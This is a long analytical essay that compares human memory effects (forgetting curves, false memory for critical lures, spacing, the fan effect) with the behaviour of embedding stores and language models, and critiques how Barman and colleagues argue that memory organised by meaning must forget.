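# Do artificial systems that match human memory share the brain's mechanisms, or only mathematical constraints?

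## Human memory effects and the systems that reproduce them

Human memory fails in predictable ways. People forget quickly at first and then more slowly, and they confidently recognise words they were never shown. Psychologists have measured such effects since the 1880s. More recently, researchers have found some of the same effects in artificial neural networks that were not designed to model human memory, and they disagree about what the match shows.

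After studying a list of words connected with sleep, such as bed, rest, awake, tired and dream, many people later report that "sleep" was on the list when it was not. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) ran published lists of this kind through a text-embedding model, a neural network that turns each word or sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with related meanings have similar embeddings. They counted a test word as "recognised" if its embedding was similar enough to those of the studied words. The model recognised 58 per cent of the unstudied words like "sleep", compared with a human rate that they put at about 55 per cent. They conclude that people and models make the error for the same reason. A critic can accept both percentages and still reject that conclusion, since two systems may make the same error for different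 reasons.

### The human effects

The forgetting curve is the oldest of the effects. The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, using himself as his only subject, learned rows of thirteen nonsense syllables and relearned them after intervals of 20 minutes to 31 days. He measured how much he had retained by how much less effort relearning took. If a row takes 25 readings the first time and 20 the second, the saving is 5 out of 25, or 20 per cent. Ebbinghaus saved 58 per cent after about 20 minutes, 34 per cent after a day and 21 per cent after 31 days. Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, repeated the experiment with Dros as the subject and found a similar curve, apart from a much lower saving of 4 per cent at 31 days.

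Many researchers describe such curves with a power function, in which retention is proportional to time raised to the power of minus b. The larger b, the forgetting exponent, is, the steeper the curve. Murre and Dros fitted an exponent of 0.13 to Ebbinghaus's savings, and exponents between 0.09 and 0.17 across all four subjects they compared. Barman and colleagues take the human value to be about 0.5. Between 19 minutes and 31 days, retention falls to a little over a third with an exponent of 0.13, but to about a fiftieth with an exponent of 0.5. Steepness also depends on what the experimenter measures. The share of syllables Dros got right on his first attempt to recite each row again fell much less steeply over the intervals than his savings did. A model that matches a human exponent therefore matches it for one measure and one kind of material.

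The sleep experiment uses the Deese–Roediger–McDermott paradigm, which James Deese devised and Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott revived in 1995. Participants study lists of fifteen words, all associated with one word that the experimenter leaves out, called the critical lure. They then either recall the list or take a recognition test, judging each word "old" or "new". The recognition test measures the false alarm rate, the share of unstudied words that a participant calls old. Experimenters compare the rate for lures with the rate for unrelated unstudied words, because someone who answers "old" to everything will accept every lure.

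People also remember more after two separate study episodes than after one unbroken ("massed") episode of the same total length, which is called the spacing effect. Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues pooled 271 comparisons in *Distributed Practice in Verbal Recall Tasks* (2006) and found that people recalled 47.3 per cent of the material after spaced study and 36.7 per cent after massed study. Only 12 comparisons showed no benefit or a reversal. The best gap between study episodes grew with the delay before the test, and for tests more than a month away it appeared to be longer than a day. This change in the best gap is harder for a model to reproduce than the benefit of spacing. Any system in which recent copies are stronger will favour spaced study if the last spaced copy is also the most recent one, but that gives no obvious reason why a gap could be too long.

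Two further effects come from free recall, in which participants study a list and then name its words in any order. In a 1962 experiment by Bennet Murdock, fifteen people heard 80 lists of 30 common words, one word a second. They recalled the first few words slightly better than the middle ones (primacy) and the last few much better (recency). Psychologists call this pattern the serial position effect. In Roediger and McDermott's shorter lists, the poorly remembered middle words were the fourth through the eighth.

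Kahana (1996), in *Associative retrieval processes in free recall*, used Murdock's data and those of two later papers to study which word people recall next after recalling one from a list. He computed the probability of each possible step, forwards or backwards through the original list. Steps to a neighbouring word were about three times as likely as steps to a remote one, a tendency called the contiguity effect. Forward steps to a neighbour were about twice as likely as backward ones. After recalling the tenth word, then, a person is more likely to recall the eleventh next than the ninth, and both are more likely than the twentieth. Kahana also fitted a leading account of free recall, the search of associative memory model, in which links between words are equally strong in both directions. The model reproduced the serial position curve reasonably well but missed the forward preference,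 and the fit improved only after he changed several of its assumptions, including the symmetry of the links.

The last effect concerns facts that share a subject. In an experiment that Anderson (1983) describes, people learned sentences that put a person in a place, such as a lawyer in a park. Each person and each place appeared in one, two or three sentences, a number called its fan. Participants then had to accept the sentences they had learned and reject new combinations of the same people and places. Their reaction times rose steadily with the fan, so the more facts they had learned about the lawyer, the longer they took to verify any one of them.

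ACT-R, Anderson's computer model of human cognition, expresses this fan effect in a formula. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models through the Lens of Cognitive Psychology* (Cao, Schooler and Zafarani, 2025) gives this formula, in which the strength of the link from a cue to one of its facts is a constant minus the natural logarithm of the cue's fan. A second fact about the lawyer therefore lowers the strength of the link to the first by 0.69, and a third lowers it by a further 0.41. Adding facts does not necessarily cause any fact to be lost. In an experiment the paper cites, a higher fan made accuracy rise more slowly over time but did not change its final level.

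### Artificial memories

"Memory" refers to different things in the systems that researchers compare with people. The simplest is a store of embeddings. A program converts each item into an embedding, a list of typically several hundred to about a thousand numbers, and stores it. To retrieve an item, the program converts the query in the same way and finds the stored embeddings closest to it in direction. It measures closeness by cosine similarity, which is calculated by multiplying the two lists number by number, adding the products, and dividing by the lengths of both embeddings. Embeddings with identical directions score 1. For recall, the program returns the item with the highest score; for recognition, it applies a threshold. The stored embeddings do not decay over time. An item becomes irretrievable when another item scores higher, or when the experimenter deliberately corrupts the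 embeddings or the query.

A large language model has a second kind of memory in its context window, the text it can process at once. An experimenter can put a study list at the start of that text and test questions at the end. Most of these models are transformers, networks built around an operation called attention. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the network computes a query and compares it with a key for every earlier token. It then combines information from those tokens, giving the most weight to the closest matches. Cao and colleagues point out that this amounts to retrieval by content, and that nothing in it fades with time. Waiting an hour before the next question has no effect, but adding text can, because the query is then compared with more keys and the window is finite.

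The third kind is stored in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed during ordinary use. A model uses its weights when it answers "Paris" to a question about the capital of France and the prompt doesn't mention Paris. Many facts depend on the same weights, so training on new material can damage old knowledge. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989 how severe this damage could be in small networks and named it catastrophic interference.

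A result from one kind of artificial memory does not necessarily hold for another. Cao and colleagues placed lists of words in the context window of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, each related to an unstudied "critical lure" such as "sleep". The model answered "old" to 11 per cent of the critical lures and 5 per cent of other unstudied words. Two smaller models rejected every lure. Barman and colleagues obtained a much higher rate for lures, 58 per cent, from a store of embeddings.

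### Interference, decay and noise

Explanations of forgetting draw on three processes. Interference occurs when a memory becomes inaccessible because other memories, called competitors, resemble it or share its retrieval cue. The fan effect is the clearest example. Decay occurs when a memory weakens with time alone. Noise is random disturbance of either the stored memory or the cue.

In people the three are hard to separate, because a person who waits a month also learns other things during that month. In Murre and Dros's experiment, Dros studied 23 to 33 other lists between first learning the 31-day lists and relearning them. The number of other lists was too closely correlated with elapsed time to separate the two effects.

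Embedding stores appeal to memory researchers largely because an experimenter can set interference, decay and noise independently. Barman and colleagues produce interference by adding thousands of other sentences to the store, decay by multiplying an item's similarity score by a factor that shrinks as the item ages, and noise by adding random numbers to the embedding. But in their forgetting and spacing experiments, most psychologists would call the noise a form of decay, because it grows with the age of the memory and so a trace deteriorates with time whether or not anything competes with it.

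### What "the same" can mean

The statement that people and an embedding model do the same thing with the word "sleep" could mean any of four things. The most modest is that they behave the same way, with both accepting the lure at similar rates. Measuring those rates tests this claim but doesn't show what causes the behaviour.

A claim of shared constraint adds that both systems meet some mathematical or statistical condition that limits their behavior. Here the condition might be that "sleep" is nearer to the studied words than unrelated words are, and that the decision depends on nearness. Any system that meets this condition will be prone to the error, regardless of what it is made of or how it reaches its decisions.

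Two systems share an algorithm if they carry out the same sequence of operations on their representations. The embedding test encodes the words, computes the cosines and applies a threshold. Many psychologists propose that people do something different: while a person reads "bed" and "tired", the concept of sleep also becomes active, and the person later mistakes this activity for a memory of having read "sleep". If they are right, people and the model make the same error and may share the constraint, but they use different algorithms.

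The strongest claim is that the model and the brain share a mechanism. A mechanism consists of parts, what the parts do and how they are organised. For the claim to be true, the materials can differ, but each working part of the model must have a counterpart in the brain that does the same job in the same arrangement, so that damage to either would have the same effects.

The neuroscientist David Marr drew a related set of distinctions in *Vision* (1982) that remain the usual vocabulary for such comparisons. He held that an information-processing system can be explained at three levels: what it computes and why, which representations and algorithm it uses, and how its physical parts carry out the algorithm. His example was a cash register. It computes addition, because addition suits the way shops charge for goods. It may add decimal digits, carrying from one column to the next, or binary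 digits, and it may do so with cogs or transistors. A shopper who checks the bill in her head computes the same thing, possibly by the same algorithm, but with different physical parts.

A claim that two systems share an algorithm belongs at Marr's middle level, and a claim that they share a mechanism extends towards the physical level. Shared constraints are harder to place. Some come from the top level, because two systems that face the same task are under pressure to solve it in similar ways. Cao and colleagues suggest a link of this kind when they compare human memory, seen as a way to predict which information a person will need, with the training of language models to predict the next token. Other constraints are mathematical and apply to any system whose representations have a certain form, whatever algorithm it uses.

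In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), the philosopher Mary Hesse divided the comparison between a model and its subject into three parts, using billiard balls as a model of gas molecules. The positive analogy contains the known likenesses, such as the fact that both move and collide. The negative analogy contains the known differences, such as colour, which molecules lack. The neutral analogy contains the properties not yet sorted into either group, and Hesse thought it the most valuable part because it gives scientists properties to test next. For the sleep experiment, the positive analogy includes the raised rate of false alarms, and the negative analogy includes the fact that human memories change with use while the model's files do not. A match in average rates doesn't show whether the lists that mislead people most are also the lists whose lures score highest in the model, so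 that property remains in the neutral analogy.

Barman and colleagues write, "These results are not an analogy." In Hesse's terms, they move the cause of the error from the neutral analogy to the positive one, and that step needs evidence beyond the matching rates. Cao and colleagues are more cautious. They measure how strongly a language model favours "old" over "new" and compare this score with activation in ACT-R, but say it is "not assumed to be mechanistically identical".

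Researchers have taken four main positions on the resemblance between human and artificial memory. Barman and colleagues hold that people and models make similar errors because both store meanings in a space with few effective dimensions, where related memories interfere with one another. Others argue that brains and models have both adapted to the same statistical patterns in their environment, which predict when information will become useful again. A third group thinks brains and transformers share an algorithm that matches the present context to an earlier one and retrieves what came with it. Sceptics reply that many different systems would produce similar curves and error rates, so the similarity reveals little about how any of them works.

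## The shared-geometry view and its embedding experiments

Barman and colleagues attribute forgetting and false memory to geometry more than to biology. A memory that stores items by meaning places related items close together. If it also retrieves by closeness, it will sometimes return a neighbour of the correct item, especially when the neighbourhood is crowded or the cue is inaccurate. They expect the same errors from any system of this kind, whether it is made of neurons or silicon. In their account, biology influences these errors by determining how noisy and crowded a particular memory is.

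This is why they insist that their results "are not an analogy". An analogy, in their sense, would mean only that brains and models behave alike, whereas they claim that both "fail for the same reason". Most of their argument concerns a shared constraint, but on false memories they also suggest that the brain has a similar mechanism, in which neural representations of related concepts lie near one another and retrieval confuses them. They tested only artificial systems, running existing neural networks on public datasets, and took the human values from published work. They declare financial interests in the company Dynamis Labs.

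The number of close competitors a memory has depends partly on how many dimensions the stored memories vary in. In 16 dimensions, about one random direction in 50 has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any given direction, compared with only about one in 80,000 in 64 dimensions. If 10,000 competitors pointed in random directions, a memory would have about 200 above that threshold in the smaller space and probably none in the larger one. Real sentences cluster by topic, so a memory will have more close competitors than this, but extra dimensions still reduce their number. The relevant measure is effective dimensionality, the number of directions in which the embeddings really vary, which can be much smaller than the number of values in each embedding. Barman and colleagues put it at about 16 for three embedding models that use 384, 768 and 1,024 values.

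### Forgetting with and without competitors

For their main forgetting curve, Barman and colleagues stored 1,000 facts spread over 30 simulated days and added 10,000 other sentences as competitors. On day 30 they queried the facts. Retrieval succeeded if the right fact had the highest score in the store, and the success rate at each age gave the forgetting curve. An item's score was its cosine similarity to the query, multiplied by a weight that depended on its age:

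weight = (1 + decay rate × age)^−0.5

With a decay rate of 0.5 per day, for example, a 30-day-old fact keeps a quarter of its similarity score, while a one-day-old competitor keeps 82 per cent. The competitor then ranks higher if its cosine similarity is more than about 31 per cent of the old fact's.

Over five runs, the fitted forgetting exponent was 0.460 ± 0.183, close to the 0.5 they take as the human value. With the same weight and no competitors, they report an exponent of about 0.009, or almost no forgetting. They conclude, "Time is not what produces forgetting here. Crowding is." The retrieval rule almost guarantees the flat curve, because even a heavily faded item ranks first if nothing competes with it. The flat curve therefore leaves open whether competition alone explains the steep one.

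In a second experiment, Barman and colleagues varied the competitors and the number of dimensions. The targets were 200 sentences, each from a different Wikipedia article. The competitors were other sentences from the same articles ("near") or sentences from different articles ("far"). They embedded all the sentences with BGE-large, then used principal component analysis to keep only the directions in which the embeddings varied most. They added random noise that grew with a memory's age. They also ran a smaller model, MiniLM, at its full 384 dimensions.

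| Model | Dimensions kept | Added competitors | Exponent b | Targets retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 64 | none | 0.009 | 99% |
| BGE-large | 64 | 10,000 near | 0.105 | 88% |
| BGE-large | 64 | 10,000 far | 0.078 | 92% |
| BGE-large | 64 | 40,000 near | 0.161 | 81% |
| BGE-large | 128 | 40,000 near | 0.020 | 98% |
| BGE-large | 256 | 40,000 near | 0.003 | 99.5% |
| BGE-large | 1,024 | 40,000 near | 0.002 | 99.8% |
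| MiniLM | 384 | none | 0.678 | 27% |
| MiniLM | 384 | 1,000 near | 1.069 | 5% |
| MiniLM | 384 | 4,000 near | no curve to fit | 0% |

In 64 dimensions, more competitors made the curve steeper, and near competitors impaired retrieval more than the same number of far ones. An interference theory predicts both results. From 128 dimensions upwards, forgetting with BGE-large almost disappeared. With MiniLM, most retrievals failed before the experimenters had added any competitors, and all failed once each target had 20. Barman and colleagues attribute MiniLM's failures to its low effective dimensionality.

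### False memories, spacing and near misses

For the false-memory test, Barman and colleagues embedded 24 published word lists and their critical lures with BGE-large, without adding competitors, noise or a time weight. They tried every similarity threshold from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.01 and chose 0.82, where no unrelated word passed. At that threshold, the false alarm rate for critical lures was 0.583. They did not use the human rate to choose the threshold, and they find the result particularly compelling because the model already made this error without being built to do so.

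The spacing-effect experiment stored each of 100 facts three times, with the copies spread over two minutes (massed), two hours, two days or two weeks. It added noise and 25,000 competitors and tested the store on day 30. Retention was 23 per cent for massed study, 29 per cent for two hours, 38 per cent for two days and 99 per cent for two weeks. Without noise, all four schedules gave nearly perfect retention.

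They also looked for tip-of-the-tongue states, in which a person is sure of knowing a word but cannot produce it. They counted a noisy query as equivalent to this state when the correct item ranked between second and twentieth and the top item had a similarity above 0.5. This happened in 3.66 per cent of cases, compared with the 1.5 per cent they give for humans.

Many theories of memory include consolidation, in which the brain reorganises memories after learning. Barman and colleagues tried a simple version, without success, on a system that learned images from 100 categories in stages. They merged nearby embeddings by averaging them, which shrank the store by 62.5 per cent. Later learning then reduced accuracy on earlier material by 39 percentage points, compared with 10 points without merging, and replaying old memories did not help. Averaging had removed the small differences in direction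 that separate similar memories. The researchers infer that the brain must do something more selective than averaging.

They use these results to rank the three effects by how much each depends on added conditions. False memories are "fully emergent", because they appear in the embeddings without any. Forgetting comes next, because it needs competitors. Spacing is the most dependent, because it needs noise and competitors in particular amounts. They expect the more emergent effects to appear in any memory that retrieves by similarity, and the more dependent ones to vary between systems.

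### How well the forgetting curves match

The exponent of 0.460 depends on settings that Barman and colleagues chose. They tried four noise levels and six decay rates, and they acknowledge that the reported value lies in a "tuned region". They claim only that reasonable settings can produce such an exponent. Even at the chosen settings, the five runs gave exponents from 0.342 to 0.823. In *The Price of Meaning*, Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) later obtained 0.440 with BGE-large, but this is weak confirmation because they had chosen the decay rate to reproduce the earlier 0.460. They describe the new value as "partially fitted".

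The human target is also uncertain, since Murre and Dros fitted an exponent of only 0.13 to Ebbinghaus's savings. For the power law itself, Barman and colleagues cite Wixted and Ebbesen's *On the Form of Forgetting* (1991), which compared six possible functions. A power function best described how people forgot words and faces and how pigeons performed on a delayed matching task. This supports the general shape of the curve, which is compatible with many exponents.

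The model's forgetting curves match human ones less closely in shape than in steepness. A power function accounts for 76 per cent of the variation in the model's curves, compared with 97 per cent or more for each of the four people whom Murre and Dros analysed. The experimenters also built some of the shape into the model. Its time weight has the same form as the formula that Murre and Dros fitted to human savings, in which one plus a constant times age is raised to a negative power. Barman and colleagues set the power in that weight to 0.5, which is also their human target. The run without competitors shows that the weight doesn't produce the curve by itself, but a power law that emerged from a weight of another form would be better evidence for geometry.

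The fiftyfold contrast that Barman and colleagues draw between exponents of 0.009 and 0.460 seems to combine two experiments. In their tables, 0.009 is the exponent for the 200 Wikipedia sentences in 64 dimensions. In that experiment, adding 10,000 near competitors raised the exponent to 0.105, and adding 10,000 far ones raised it to 0.078. Competition therefore multiplied the exponent by about nine to twelve, which is still a large effect, but the curve remained much flatter than the one they take to be human.

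The results on dimensionality are harder to reconcile with the theory. The first paper estimates an effective dimensionality of 16.3 for BGE-large and 15.7 for MiniLM. If that number determined vulnerability, the two models should have forgotten at similar rates. Instead, BGE-large with all 1,024 dimensions retrieved almost every target among 40,000 near competitors, while MiniLM lost most targets with no competitors added. Some other difference between the models, or in how the experimenters prepared their embeddings, must be responsible. The later paper reports much higher values on the same measure, 158 and 127, and argues that a local measure of dimensionality matters more.

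The comparison with the brain has a similar problem. Barman and colleagues cite estimates of 100 to 500 effective dimensions for activity in the cortex and place human memory near the point where interference begins to matter. But in their experiment, BGE-large had an exponent of only 0.020 at 128 dimensions and 0.003 at 256. If those dimensions are comparable with the cortical ones, a brain across most of that range should forget almost nothing through this kind of interference. Barman and colleagues call the comparison "a plausibility argument (not a direct bridge)" and note that the estimates vary with brain area and method of analysis.

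### How well the false-memory rates match

A false alarm rate of 0.583 means that 14 of the 24 lures passed the threshold. Each additional lure that passes raises the rate by about four percentage points, and a small change in the threshold can change how many pass. In the four lists whose scores Barman and colleagues print in their supplement, the lures scored 0.819 ("rough"), 0.821 ("sleep"), 0.830 ("needle") and 0.835 ("sweet"). Three of the four pass at a threshold of 0.82, all pass at 0.81 and none pass at 0.84. The requirement that no unrelated word should pass doesn't single out 0.82, because every higher threshold also meets it.

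Barman and colleagues reply, reasonably, that the whole range of thresholds is more informative than any single one. Lures scored well above unrelated words, which averaged between 0.67 and 0.70 on the same four lists, so the model accepts more lures than unrelated words across a wide range of thresholds. The evidence for a raised false alarm rate is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a rate near 55 per cent.

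The human figure of 55 per cent is the rate at which people produced the lure in free recall in Roediger and McDermott's second experiment, whereas the model's test was a form of recognition. On the recognition test in the same experiment, people accepted 81 per cent of the lures from lists they had already tried to recall and 72 per cent from lists they had not. The model's 58 per cent is well below both rates.

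The model also separates studied words from lures better than people do. In Roediger and McDermott's recognition test, people accepted lures about as often as studied words. On the lists that they had not tried to recall, they accepted 65 per cent of studied words, slightly fewer than the lures. In the model, every studied word on the four printed lists scored 1.000, presumably because each was compared with its own stored copy. A threshold of 0.9 would accept all of these studied words and reject all four lures. The scores that decide the test therefore separate the two groups completely, even though Barman and colleagues describe the lures as "geometrically indistinguishable from studied items" and a map of the embeddings places "sleep" inside the cluster of words from its list. People's trouble with the lures seems to involve some loss of information about which words they studied, and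 no such loss occurs in this model.

The later paper reports the same rate of 0.583 for BGE-large, but at a threshold of 0.864. None of the four printed lures would have passed that threshold, so the two papers cannot have used the same similarity score. In the later paper, Barman and colleagues compared each word with the average of the studied embeddings. The rate for MiniLM was 0.208, or 5 of 24 lures. They attribute the gap between the models to different thresholds and to BGE-large placing related words in tighter clusters. In the first paper, they had cautioned that they were applying a sentence model to isolated words and that other models might give different rates.

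### Spacing and tip-of-the-tongue states

The model's retention under the four spacing schedules followed the human order, but the differences between schedules were too large. Barman and colleagues give human retention as 65 per cent after long spacing and 30 per cent after massed study, whereas the model's was 99 and 23 per cent. Even those human figures show a bigger benefit from spacing than the review they cite by Cepeda and colleagues, in which retention averaged 47 per cent after spaced study and 37 per cent after massed study.

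The benefit of spacing in the simulation also has a cause that could not explain the human results. The spaced facts did better because their latest copies were newer when tested. All the tests took place on day 30, when the last copy of a massed fact was 30 days old and the last copy of a fact with long spacing was only 14 days old. The noise grows with the square root of a copy's age. At the chosen noise level, a copy of an embedding has an expected cosine similarity with the original of about 0.73 after 14 days and about 0.59 after 30 days.

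Experiments with people usually remove this advantage. Cepeda, Vul and colleagues (2008) measured the delay before the test from the second study session, so the material was equally recent whatever the gap between sessions. People still benefit from spacing under these conditions, but the simulation should show no benefit. It might even favour massed study, because the earlier copies of the spaced facts would be older and noisier. Barman and colleagues concede that their result does not yet show more than an advantage for the most recent trace, and they place spacing at the weak end of their ranking.

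For tip-of-the-tongue states, the problem is the human figure of 1.5 per cent. Barman and colleagues take it from a 1966 study in which the psychologists Roger Brown and David McNeill read people definitions of rare words and asked for the words. *A Review of the Tip-of-the-Tongue Experience* (Brown, 1991) reports that the study found such states on 13 per cent of attempts, and that later laboratory studies found rates of 11 to 26 per cent. By these figures, the model's rate of 3.66 per cent is too low. Barman and colleagues thought it was too high and attributed the excess to their loose definition of the state, which cannot explain a rate that is too low.

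However, no single human rate is a fair target, because the rate depends on what people have to retrieve. Brown also mentions a study in which people naming pictured objects were blocked on only about 1 per cent of them. The definitions differ too. A person in a tip-of-the-tongue state has no answer but is confident that one is coming, can often give the word's first letter, and finds the word about half the time while still searching. The model ranks a wrong item first, and nothing in the test corresponds to the person's confidence. Barman and colleagues claim only a qualitative resemblance.

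### What the mismatches mean for the theory

Barman and colleagues use the mismatches to infer what biology adds to geometry. They suggest that the exponent varies more between runs than in human data because brains have stabilising processes, such as attention. They attribute the exaggerated spacing effect to their settings for noise and competition, which they suggest biology would balance better. These are reasonable ideas for further work. But if they credit geometry for every match and use biology to explain every mismatch, the comparison with human data can't count against the theory.

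Their ranking is easier to test, because it predicts that false alarms to lures will appear in any memory that retrieves by similarity of meaning. The results in *The Price of Meaning* fit this prediction. Both embedding models accepted some lures at thresholds meant to exclude unrelated words, while a search system that matched keywords instead of meanings accepted none. But the false-alarm rate differed almost threefold between BGE-large and MiniLM, so this general kind of geometry does not by itself determine the rate, and a model can have it without coming close to the human rate.

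## The argument that memory organised by meaning must forget

BGE-large and MiniLM accepted critical lures at very different rates, but both accepted some. In *The Price of Meaning*, Barman and colleagues argue that some false acceptances were unavoidable. They define a broad class of memory systems that retrieve by meaning, and try to prove that every system in the class will forget as it grows and will mistake some new items for stored ones. If the proof holds and human memory belongs to the class, people and embedding models share this constraint, however different their parts and algorithms are.

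### The five axioms

A memory belongs to the class if it meets five conditions, or axioms. In plain words:

1. Retrieval depends on a single score. The score rises with the sum of the products of the query's and the item's numbers, as cosine similarity does.
2. Only meaning is relevant. Nothing else about an item, such as when the memory stored it, helps to decide whether it answers the query.
3. The encoding is efficient. The memory can keep only a limited amount of information about each item, and it keeps what is most useful for retrieval.
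4. No item is isolated. Around almost every item, the share of possible items within a small distance r is roughly proportional to r to the power of d, where d is the local number of dimensions.
5. The lure lies among the studied words. Its representation is within a distance δ of some weighted average of theirs.

The main results need only some of the five. The proof about forgetting uses only the scoring rule and the assumption that no item is isolated. The proof about lures uses the scoring rule and the lure's position.

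The axioms about relevance and efficiency support a separate result, that the number of useful dimensions is finite. A memory with limited resources keeps the directions of meaning that matter most and drops the rest, so longer embeddings do not necessarily hold more usable meaning. The proof does not show that the number is small. Barman and colleagues base their estimate of 10 to 50 dimensions for natural language on measurements.

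### From nearby competitors to a forgetting curve

Imagine a neighbourhood around one stored item that contains everything similar enough to be retrieved in its place. Since no item is isolated, each new arrival has some chance, μ, of landing in that neighbourhood and becoming a competitor. If Λ is the expected number of arrivals since the memory stored the item, the expected number of competitors is μΛ. When arrivals are independent, the probability that none of them has become a competitor is

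R = exp(−μΛ)

Barman and colleagues treat this probability as the item's retention. If μ is 0.0001, the item is expected to have one competitor after 10,000 arrivals, and its retention is 37 per cent. After 40,000 arrivals it is expected to have four, and its retention is 2 per cent. Retention approaches zero if arrivals never stop.

The formula assumes an item is lost once a single competitor arrives, which is a strong simplification. In an embedding store with no time weight, a perfectly accurate query has a cosine similarity of 1 with the item's own embedding, so a competitor can outrank the item only when the query is inaccurate. The size of the neighbourhood, and therefore μ, depends on noise as well as on where the items lie.

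Turning the formula into a curve over time requires an assumption about how often new items arrive. In text, a topic that has just come up tends to come up again soon and then less and less often. Barman and colleagues therefore let the arrival rate fall in proportion to time to the power of minus α. They measure an α of 0.459 on Wikipedia and cite a value of 0.513 that John Anderson and Lael Schooler found in newspaper text. The retention of a single item is then

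R(t) = exp(−c × t^(1−α))

where c is larger for items in more crowded neighbourhoods. Mathematicians call this function a stretched exponential. If α is 0.5 and an item has a retention of 90 per cent after one day, it has 81 per cent after four days and 35 per cent after 100 days. With an ordinary exponential, it would have almost nothing left after 100 days.

A stretched exponential is not the power function that researchers usually fit to human forgetting. The power function appears when one averages over many items. Items in crowded neighbourhoods disappear early, and those that survive tend to have few competitors, so the average curve flattens more than the curve for any one item. If the density of items with very small c is proportional to c to the power of β − 1, the average at long delays is a power function with the exponent

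b = β(1 − α)

With the Wikipedia value of α, the exponent is 0.54 when β is 1 and 0.27 when β is 0.5. Barman and colleagues expect exponents from 0.3 to 0.6 for "reasonable" values of β, but they give no measurement of β. A β of 0.92 would produce their human target of 0.5, and a β of 0.24 would produce the 0.13 that Murre and Dros fitted to Ebbinghaus's savings data. Until someone measures β independently, the formula is compatible with both exponents.

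The formula for b, the forgetting exponent at long delays, does not include μ, the chance that an item meets a competitor. Doubling that chance for every item would make the memory forget sooner but leave b unchanged. Geometry can affect b only through β, which describes how unevenly crowding is spread across items, while α comes from the environment. Barman and colleagues acknowledge this division. Geometry's limited role weakens any argument that a human-like exponent implies a shared geometry, especially since averaging over unequal items can produce power functions in systems without embeddings.

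Their simulations do not test the formula directly either. In the proof, an old item is at a disadvantage because more competitors have arrived since it was stored. In the simulations, each search covered all the competitors, so old and new targets faced the same number, and age mattered through the noise and the time weight instead.

The forgetting proof concerns approximate retrieval from a continuous space. Memory for meaning is one example, but the proof does not depend on meaning. A memory that stored people by height and weight, and returned the closest match to a rough description, could also meet both axioms, and would then mistake more people for one another as it grew.

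### Why the memory accepts lures

The proof about lures is short. Let f be the score that a word receives from a query of length 1, τ the threshold for answering "old", and m a margin by which every studied word passes. Each studied word then scores at least τ + m. Suppose the lure's representation is exactly a weighted average of the studied words' representations. Because the score is a sum of products, the score of an average equals the average of the scores:

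f(lure) = a₁f(word₁) + a₂f(word₂) + … ≥ τ + m

The weights a₁, a₂ and so on are not negative and add up to 1. An average of numbers that are all at least τ + m is also at least τ + m, so a lure at the average passes too. If the lure lies a distance δ from the average, its score can be at most δ lower, so it still passes whenever δ is smaller than m. When δ is zero, no threshold can accept all the studied words and reject the lure.

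The proof assumes that the memory compares every word with the same query. In *The Price of Meaning*, that query was the average of the studied embeddings. Suppose two studied words point 60 degrees apart and the lure points midway between them. Compared with the average direction, the lure scores 1 and each studied word scores 0.87, so any threshold that accepts the studied words also accepts the lure. But the memory could compare each test word with the closest stored copy, as Barman and colleagues apparently did in the first paper. Then the studied words score 1, the lure scores 0.87, and a threshold of 0.9 separates them. The embeddings are the same in both cases, so a memory that organises words by meaning can still distinguish the lures if it keeps a separate copy of each studied word and looks for an exact match.

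The proof also conflicts with the reported rates. Barman and colleagues write that δ was smaller than the margin for all 24 lures, which they take as confirmation of the premise. If that were true at the thresholds they used, the memory would have accepted every lure, but BGE-large accepted only 14 and MiniLM only five. The premise must have failed for the rejected lures, or the margins must refer to a different threshold. Either way, the proof does not explain why BGE-large's rate was 58 per cent.

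### Five kinds of artificial memory

Barman and colleagues tested five systems to see how far the predicted errors extend beyond embedding stores. The vector store used BGE-large, much as before. The graph memory linked MiniLM embeddings whose cosine similarity exceeded 0.7, then retrieved items with PageRank, an algorithm that follows links outwards from the query. To test the context window, they put the facts and a question into the prompt of Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. To test the model's weights, they asked it factual questions without supplying any facts. The last system ranked texts with BM25, a formula based on the words they share with the query, and then used Qwen2.5-7B to re-rank the best 50 matches.

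| System | Forgetting | Lures accepted | Retention, massed study | Retention, longest spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector store | b = 0.440 | 58.3% | 36% | 90% |
| Graph | b = 0.478 | 20.8% | 92% | nearly 100% |
| Context window | collapse near 120 competitors | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Weights | accuracy falls from 100% to 11% | 0% | not tested | not tested |
| Keyword search | b = 0 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

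The vector store and the graph behaved as the theory predicts. Both forgot gradually, and in the vector store the forgetting exponent was below 0.01 when there were no competitors. But both retrieve from embeddings, so their agreement is weaker evidence of generality than agreement between unrelated systems would be.

When the facts were in its context window, Qwen2.5-7B answered almost perfectly with fewer than 100 competing facts and almost always failed with 200 or more. Barman and colleagues suggest that the model can compensate for similar facts until they exceed its attention capacity. They describe the change as a sudden collapse, but their fitted curve is more gradual, with accuracies of about 89 per cent for 50 competing facts, 65 per cent for 100 and 8 per cent for 200.

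Adding facts also makes the prompt longer, so the failure could come from length instead of similarity. Length alone does not usually make such models fail. *NoLiMa* (2025), a test of twelve language models that accept at least 128,000 tokens, reports that models perform nearly perfectly on earlier tests in which a question shares words with the fact it asks about. Finding the fact is harder when only an association links it to the question. That result fits the idea that retrieval by meaning is more fragile than retrieval by exact match, but it does not explain why retrieval collapses at a couple of hundred short facts. Replacing the competing facts with unrelated text of the same length would show whether similarity was responsible.

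The evidence from the model's weights is correlational. Barman and colleagues took 14,267 questions from the public dataset PopQA and counted how many Wikipedia sentences resembled each question. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy was 100 per cent on questions with fewer than 50 similar sentences, 26 per cent on those with 50 to 200, and 11 per cent on those with more than 1,000. They interpret the decline as interference between facts in the weights. But they measured similarity with BGE-large, not inside Qwen2.5-7B, and did not add or remove any facts from its training. Questions with many similar sentences may be harder for other reasons, such as being about less familiar people.

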